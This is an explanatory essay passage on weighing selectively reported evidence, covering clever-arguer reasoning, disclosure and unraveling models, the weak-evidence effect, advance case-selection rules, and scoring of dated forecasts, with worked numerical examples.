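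The adjustment also doesn't correct for selective reporting. If the researchers chose the estimate of 1.10 from a range of specifications because it was significant, the interval is still centered on the wrong number. A better starting point is the middle of the estimates from the specifications that answer the question well.

### Believing a claim and acting on it

One objection to standards like these is that they would leave people exposed to real dangers. Wang and Schneeweiss acknowledge that many questions may never have trials to compare observational studies with. Nobody will randomly assign children to breathe polluted air for twenty years, so a regulator who waits for certainty will never act.

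The standards are easier to meet when the effect is large. Long-term smokers are more than ten times as likely to get lung cancer as people who have never smoked, and an error of 10% or 15% would not change the conclusion that smoking greatly raises the risk. With a method error of 0.10, a very large study can distinguish any hazard ratio above about 1.22 from no effect. Smaller risks are harder to establish, but they can still matter a great deal if millions of people are exposed.

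When only observational data can test a claim, it helps to separate how likely the claim is from whether to act on it. In the example, the adjusted estimate gives about an 82% probability that the exposure is harmful, if the reader had no view beforehand and nobody selected the result. The published interval would have implied more than 99.9%. Whether 82% is enough depends on the consequences of acting and of doing nothing.

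Suppose the exposure is a food dye that would cost $1 million a year to replace and, if it is harmful, does $50 million of damage a year. Replacing it is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 2%, so a regulator could act on much weaker evidence than this. Suppose instead that the exposure is a drug that prevents 500 deaths a year and may cause 100. Withdrawing it would be a mistake even if the harm were certain, unless patients had a good alternative.

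A regulator can therefore ban the dye and still say that the evidence is uncertain. Exaggerating the evidence to justify the ban would mislead researchers who later cite the harm as established and build on it. The regulator may also be able to improve the evidence by introducing the ban first in a randomly chosen half of the country's regions and comparing illness rates there with those in the other half.

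A company that wants to keep selling a product has to meet the same standard. A confidence interval for the relative risk from 0.90 to 1.35 doesn't prove safety, because it includes a 35% increase in risk. A company could also hide a real harm by choosing poor specifications, so a null result is reassuring only if the analysis could have detected a harm large enough to matter.

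## Judging claims that rest on chosen examples and arguments

Some claims have no data set that an outsider could reanalyze. People usually support such claims with a few historical cases and some reasoning, for example when they argue about whether arms races lead to war, what causes a rare disaster or how a technology will change the world in fifty years. They choose which cases and arguments to mention, much as a researcher chooses which specifications to report. *Filtered evidence*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines the term as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and adds that it can be highly misleading but still useful.

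### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to say anything false, but not to leave things out. The arguer truthfully points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps. If there are enough signs to choose from, a buyer who can't inspect the box and takes each statement at face value will come to believe whatever the arguer wants.

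Yudkowsky's answer is that the buyer should update on the fact that this speaker chose to say this, and not just on the stamp:

odds after = odds before × Pr(speaker says this, if the claim is true) / Pr(speaker says this, if the claim is false)

If the clever arguer would have found something equally good to say about an empty box, the two probabilities are the same and the buyer has learned nothing. This rule also gave the different answers in the coin example.

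### Five cases out of forty

Suppose someone claims that arms races tend to end in war, and suppose there have been forty arms races. Each had a 60% chance of ending in war if the claim is true, and a 40% chance if it is false. These numbers are invented. If the cases are independent, each war multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each peaceful ending divides them by 1.5. The last column assumes that the listener initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true.

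| What the listener learns | Odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Five arms races chosen in advance all ended in war | 7.6 to 1 for | 88% |
| An advocate searched all forty and names five that ended in war | About even | 50% |
| An advocate shows that at least twenty of the forty ended in war | 7 to 1 for | 88% |
| Of all forty, 18 ended in war and 22 did not | 5 to 1 against | 16% |

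The advocate's five cases are almost worthless as evidence because, even if the claim is false, the chance that at least five of the forty ended in war is more than 99.99%. Twenty wars would be stronger evidence, since the chance of at least twenty is 93% if the claim is true and 13% if it is false. An advocate's examples can therefore be good evidence if they make up a large share of the available cases.

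The second and fourth rows could describe the same history. An advocate who knows about all forty cases can accurately name five wars and leave the listener at 50%, even though the full record is evidence against the advocate's claim. A listener who takes the five cases at face value will end up above 50%.

A full count is also uncertain. If someone reclassified three debatable cases as wars, the count would be 21 to 19, and the odds would be 2.25:1 in favor of the claim. Arms races may also share causes, as when several countries join the same war. If each case therefore provided only a quarter as much evidence as an independent one, the odds against the claim would fall from 5:1 to 1.5:1.

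### Correcting for a speaker's bias

A listener who knows that a speaker is biased can correct for the bias, but can't recover all the information that selection removed. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a speaker who has many true anecdotes and can pass on only one. The listener knows how many there are and what the speaker wants, and adjusts for both. The speaker therefore can't mislead the listener on average, but the listener still loses precision.

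For example, suppose each anecdote equals the truth plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of forty anecdotes is typically off by 0.16. The highest of the forty is on average about 2.2 too high, and a listener who corrects for this by subtracting 2.2 is still typically off by about 0.48, three times the typical error of the average.

Haghtalab and colleagues show that even a small difference between what the speaker and the listener want can lead the speaker to choose extreme anecdotes. If extreme anecdotes are common, a listener may learn more from someone who shares their aims and has a single anecdote than from an expert who has hundreds but different aims. A speaker who can commit to a rule in advance, such as a newspaper with a reputation to protect, does best by choosing the most representative anecdote. In real arguments, listeners seldom know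 how many anecdotes the speaker had, so they can't fully correct for the bias.

### When silence is informative

An advocate's omissions can be as informative as what they include. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods for free will all do so, because buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, describe how this "unraveling" works. The best seller discloses first, to stand out. The second-best is then the best of those still silent, so it has the same reason to disclose, and this continues until only the worst is left.

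Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody disclosed, buyers would expect an average of 50, so every seller above 50 would gain by disclosing. The silent sellers would then average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. This would continue until buyers expected any silent seller to have a quality of zero.

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind this result, including that sellers know their own quality, disclosure costs nothing, quality has a single dimension, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. When these assumptions fail, silence is weaker evidence of low quality, as the same example shows.

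| Situation | Who stays silent | Average quality of silent sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Every seller knows their quality and can prove it for free | Only the worst | 0 |
| Proof costs as much as 10 points of quality | Sellers below 20 | 10 |
| One seller in five doesn't know their quality | The uninformed, and informed sellers below 31 | 31 |
| Half of the sellers don't know their quality | The uninformed, and informed sellers below 41 | 41 |

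Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat ignorance as a kind of disclosure cost. Listeners can't see a speaker's cost, which is infinite for someone with nothing to show. The quality listeners expect from a silent speaker, P, is the average quality x among speakers for whom x is less than P + c, where c is the speaker's cost. With a fixed cost of 10 in the example, P = (P + 10)/2, so P is 10. Bertomeu and colleagues also show that if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, silence looks so bad that everyone discloses despite the cost.

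These results suggest asking an advocate who offers five cases how many they looked at. If the advocate kept a list but won't share it, the other cases are probably unfavorable. The lack of an answer means much less if the advocate never counted or would need a month to find out. A missing date can also suggest that the evidence is old. In the model in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), people with fresh observations pay to certify the age of those observations, while people with sufficiently old ones stay silent.

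People are often too trusting when a source leaves information out. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told. The results suggest that receivers need repeated feedback to learn this skepticism, and readers of history or long-range forecasts hardly ever get any.

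Silence is sometimes even a good sign, since an expert who doesn't mention a minor supporting case may have better ones. Harbaugh and To (2005), in *False Modesty*, show that when the listener has other information about the speaker, the weakest speakers with good news have the most reason to announce it, so announcing it can look bad. One test of this theory looked at which academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi.

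### When a weak argument lowers belief

A listener who expects a speaker's best argument and hears a poor one should become less confident in the speaker's claim. Suppose an advocate has a 70% chance of having strong evidence if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and always has some weak evidence to offer. A listener who starts out 50% confident in the claim should move to 78% after hearing strong evidence (0.7/0.9). After hearing only weak evidence for the claim, the listener should drop to 27% (0.3/1.1).

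Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain "damning with faint praise" as an inference from what is left out. If a job reference mentions only James's manners and punctuality, the employer infers that there was nothing good to say about what an employer most wants to know.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested when weak evidence backfires. They asked 723 people to judge whether five hidden sticks, each one to nine inches long, averaged more or less than five inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks revealed one of them, hoping the judge would say "longer" (or, for other participants, "shorter"). If a contestant arguing for "longer" shows the longest stick and it is six inches, the other four are no longer than that, so the average is probably below five.

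Earlier in the experiment, participants had predicted which stick each contestant would show. About two-thirds expected the most extreme one. When these people saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the average for the others stayed at 50.1. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what listeners expect of the speaker, although a game with five sticks and known motives is much simpler than a real debate.

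The economist Bryan Caplan makes a bolder version of the argument on Econlib. Caplan says that when someone sends you an article supporting a claim, you should ask whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than you expected. By this reasoning, mediocre arguments from a brilliant friend should lower your belief in the claim. Caplan, for example, describes thinking less of the "social justice" movement because of the links that a very intelligent acquaintance posts on Twitter.

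One reader pointed out in the comments that people on social media rarely try to make the best possible case, since they post largely to show which side they are on. Another noted that under this rule, brilliant people would persuade Caplan least because he expects so much of them. The rule is sound, but it applies only if the speaker knew the subject well, wanted to persuade this listener, and had the time and space to make their best argument. A lawyer's closing speech meets these conditions much better than a link on Twitter.

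A speaker can also exploit listeners who reason like this. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects that the clever arguer could pretend to argue for the wrong box and do it badly. The listener would then need to consider whether the speaker was pretending, and the speaker could plan for that too.

### Why nobody can do the full calculation

To follow Yudkowsky's rule exactly, a listener would have to consider every way the speaker might be choosing what to say. Abram Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) that no computable procedure can do this in general, even when the speaker is honest and easy to predict.

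Suppose a speaker recites provable statements of arithmetic in an order that a short computer program could produce. The listener trusts the speaker to say only true things and initially thinks the speaker might be following this program. After hearing enough statements that fit the program, the listener becomes nearly certain that the speaker is following it. The listener should now give a high probability to every provable statement, including those not yet recited, and a low probability to every disprovable one.

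A computer that could calculate those beliefs could also separate all provable statements from all disprovable ones, which logicians have shown no program can do. The listener therefore has to give up something, such as considering so many possible speakers, having consistent beliefs or being certain that the speaker is honest. In this example, it is easy to predict the speaker's next sentence but impossible to work out everything that the speaker's habits imply about the truth.

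Demski's argument concerns an unlimited range of mathematical statements. In the arms race example, the listener considers only one or two ways of choosing cases, so they can still calculate the odds. But the argument does mean that no general formula can replace judgment about which explanations of a speaker's choices to take seriously.

### Filtering as an all-purpose excuse

Yudkowsky warns against rejecting unwelcome arguments just because someone chose them, since that is true of almost every argument. People who are annoyed by an opposing argument usually already know the subject, including the best arguments for their own side. They have no reason to assume that the speaker is hiding more evidence for that side, so the opposing argument should still count as evidence (in his example, "a blue stamp on box B is still evidence"). Someone who hears about a subject for the first time, and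 from only one side, has much more reason to be suspicious.

A commenter on *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky's earlier essay about the clever arguer, notes that "my opponent is only arguing cleverly" is just what a paid arguer would say. A fair reader discounts arguments they like for the same reasons they discount arguments they dislike.

Selection also matters less for arguments that a listener can check completely. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who presents it or why. One arms race that ended without war refutes the claim that arms races always end in war, even if an advocate searched for years to find that example. Selection misleads listeners when they treat a few chosen cases as typical of the rest.

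### Asking how someone found the examples

The easiest check is to ask how the speaker found the examples, how many they considered and what would have made them leave one out. Even a small doubt about the answer matters a lot. For example, a speaker who names five arms races that all ended in war may have chosen the five before looking at the outcomes, or picked them afterwards from all forty arms races.

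| Listener's initial confidence that the speaker fixed the cases in advance | Odds in favor of the claim |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.6 to 1 |
| 99% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.07 to 1 |

The odds fall quickly because a speaker who picked the cases could always find five wars that fit, while one who chose them in advance would rarely find that all five did. A perfect set of examples is therefore a reason to suspect selection. A speaker who includes two awkward cases may be more convincing than one who includes none, though a skilled advocate knows this and may include some on purpose.

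Asking people how they found their examples takes only a few minutes, but they often don't know. A case may come to mind because it is famous, and it may be famous because it ended dramatically, so the speaker can sincerely deny having selected anything.

### Setting the rule before looking at the cases

It is better to decide which cases count before finding out what they show. *The Ulysses Principle* (Møller and Skaaning, 2021) proposes criteria for social scientists who rely on the work of historians, meant to prevent both confirmation bias and convenience sampling (using whatever is easiest to find). The name refers to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. In *The Problem of History Revisited*, a blog post explaining the idea, Møller quotes an older complaint that such social scientists play "pick-and-mix" in history's sweetshop.

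For arms races, the rule might include every pair of rival states since 1815 in which both raised military spending by at least half within ten years. Someone who doesn't know the claim could then record whether each pair went to war within the next five years.

The rule should select cases by their supposed cause, not by their outcome. Suppose nine of the last ten financial crises followed a boom in lending. A list of crises doesn't show how common booms are, so it can't show whether they make a crisis more likely. If 90 of 300 country-decades had a boom, then a crisis followed 10% of booms (9 of 90), compared with 0.5% of the other decades (1 of 210). Booms would then be a serious warning sign, although most end without a crisis. But if 270 of the 300 decades had a boom, the crisis rate would be 3.3% with or without one (9 of 270 and 1 of 30), and booms would make no difference.

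*Reading History Forward*, an article on historical method, describes how knowing an outcome leads scholars to select evidence one-sidedly. Anyone who knows that war broke out in 1914 will notice the arms race before it and may overlook a similar one that did not lead to war.

Counting all the cases properly may take months, and the count can't include cases nobody wrote down. Møller stresses in *The Problem of History* that much of what we believe about the past comes from narratives written long afterward or from single, often biased sources. Suppose we want to know whether 60% of arms races end in war or only 40%. If 24 of 40 recorded arms races ended in war, the count seems to favor 60% by 26 to 1. But if historians were twice as likely to record an arms race that ended in war as one that didn't, the same count would favor 40% by 8 to 1.

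Setting a rule also doesn't help much if the person who sets it already knows the cases, since they can choose a starting date or a spending threshold that gives the answer they want. Letting a critic propose the rule, or trying several and reporting them all, is safer. For outsiders who have to judge a finished article, Møller (2019), in *Feet of Clay?*, proposes four simple criteria for spotting unconvincing uses of historians' work, and argues that bringing in historians as reviewers is not the solution.

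### Hearing the best opposing advocate

Courts rely on two opposed advocates because one side or the other will have a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when the choice is between two boxes. But many real questions have more than two possible answers, and a two-sided debate may leave out the right one.

The debate also has to be long enough. If one advocate names five arms races that ended in war and the other names five that didn't, the listener learns almost nothing, since both could have done this whether or not the claim is true. If both can continue until they run out of cases, the listener will learn that 18 arms races ended in war and 22 didn't. When time is short, it is better for the advocates to agree on a list of cases and argue only about how to classify them.

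The opponent should actually hold the opposing view and know the subject, because a supporter who summarizes the other side chooses which of its arguments to include. Finding a good opponent can take a few hours of reading, and consulting one doesn't always work. One side may have more money or better speakers, and some true claims have no capable defender because nobody gains from defending them. Both sides may also share a mistake, such as believing that a certain treaty prevented a war.

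### Counting independent arguments

If one argument doubles the odds that a claim is true, three independent arguments of that strength multiply the odds by eight, but ten articles that repeat the same argument only double the odds. A reader can check for repetition by tracing each article to its source and asking which arguments would be weaker if that source were wrong. If one discovery would undermine four arguments, they should count as little more than one. Triangulation applies the same reasoning to methods.

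Long-range predictions often rest on a chain of steps rather than several arguments for one conclusion. If a prediction needs five things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the prediction has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Adding another plausible step makes the story more detailed but less likely. The calculation can also understate the chance of the outcome, which may be reachable by routes the author didn't describe.

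Tracing sources can take days, and arguments can share a weakness that doesn't appear in their citations. For example, five experts who studied under the same teacher may reach the same conclusion for reasons that seem separate.

### Scoring dated predictions

Forecasts make it harder for an advocate to choose only cases that support a claim, because the outcomes aren't known yet. Someone who claims to understand why arms races lead to war can publish the probability that each current rivalry will lead to war by a given date, with a rule for deciding whether it did. Readers can later score these forecasts by the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which the Center for Open Science used in its replication contest.

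A record of predictions is useful only if it is complete. If 100 commentators each toss a coin to predict whether a recession will occur in each of five years, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be right every time, and that person will probably be the one invited onto television.

Scoring theories by their predictions can take many events. Suppose one theory gives each of a series of events a 70% chance, another gives each 50%, and the first theory is right. On average, it takes about 36 independent events for the results to favor the right theory by 20 to 1. Theories about rare events take much longer to test. If one theory puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, a century without one favors the lower figure by only 2.5 to 1.

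The best available test for these questions is usually a near-term prediction on which the theories disagree, such as how often minor accidents will happen in the next five years. A theory can predict minor accidents accurately and still be wrong about catastrophes, so its success supports it only to the extent that the two have the same causes. Someone may decline to make any near-term prediction because their theory doesn't imply one, but if the theory is supposed to explain events that happen every year, the refusal is a reason to doubt it.

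### Stating the remaining uncertainty

After these checks, a reader should still allow for the chance that the whole argument is unsound. Suppose an argument about the next fifty years would justify 95% confidence in its conclusion if its reasoning holds. A reader who thinks there is a 70% chance that it holds, and who would otherwise give the conclusion a 50% chance, should be about 82% confident (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%).

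A probability is more useful when it comes with the evidence it depends on. A reader might write, "I think there is about a 30% chance that arms races tend to end in war. I have seen eleven cases, all from two books that support the claim. A count by someone with no stake in the answer could change my estimate to 10% or 70%." Other people can then see which evidence is missing and how much it could change the estimate.

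This kind of statement is a disadvantage in debate, because an advocate who says 95% sounds better informed than one who says 30% and explains why. The numbers can also look more exact than they are. Nobody measured the 70% chance that the reasoning holds, and two careful readers could easily choose 50% and 90%, which would give overall probabilities of 73% and 91%.
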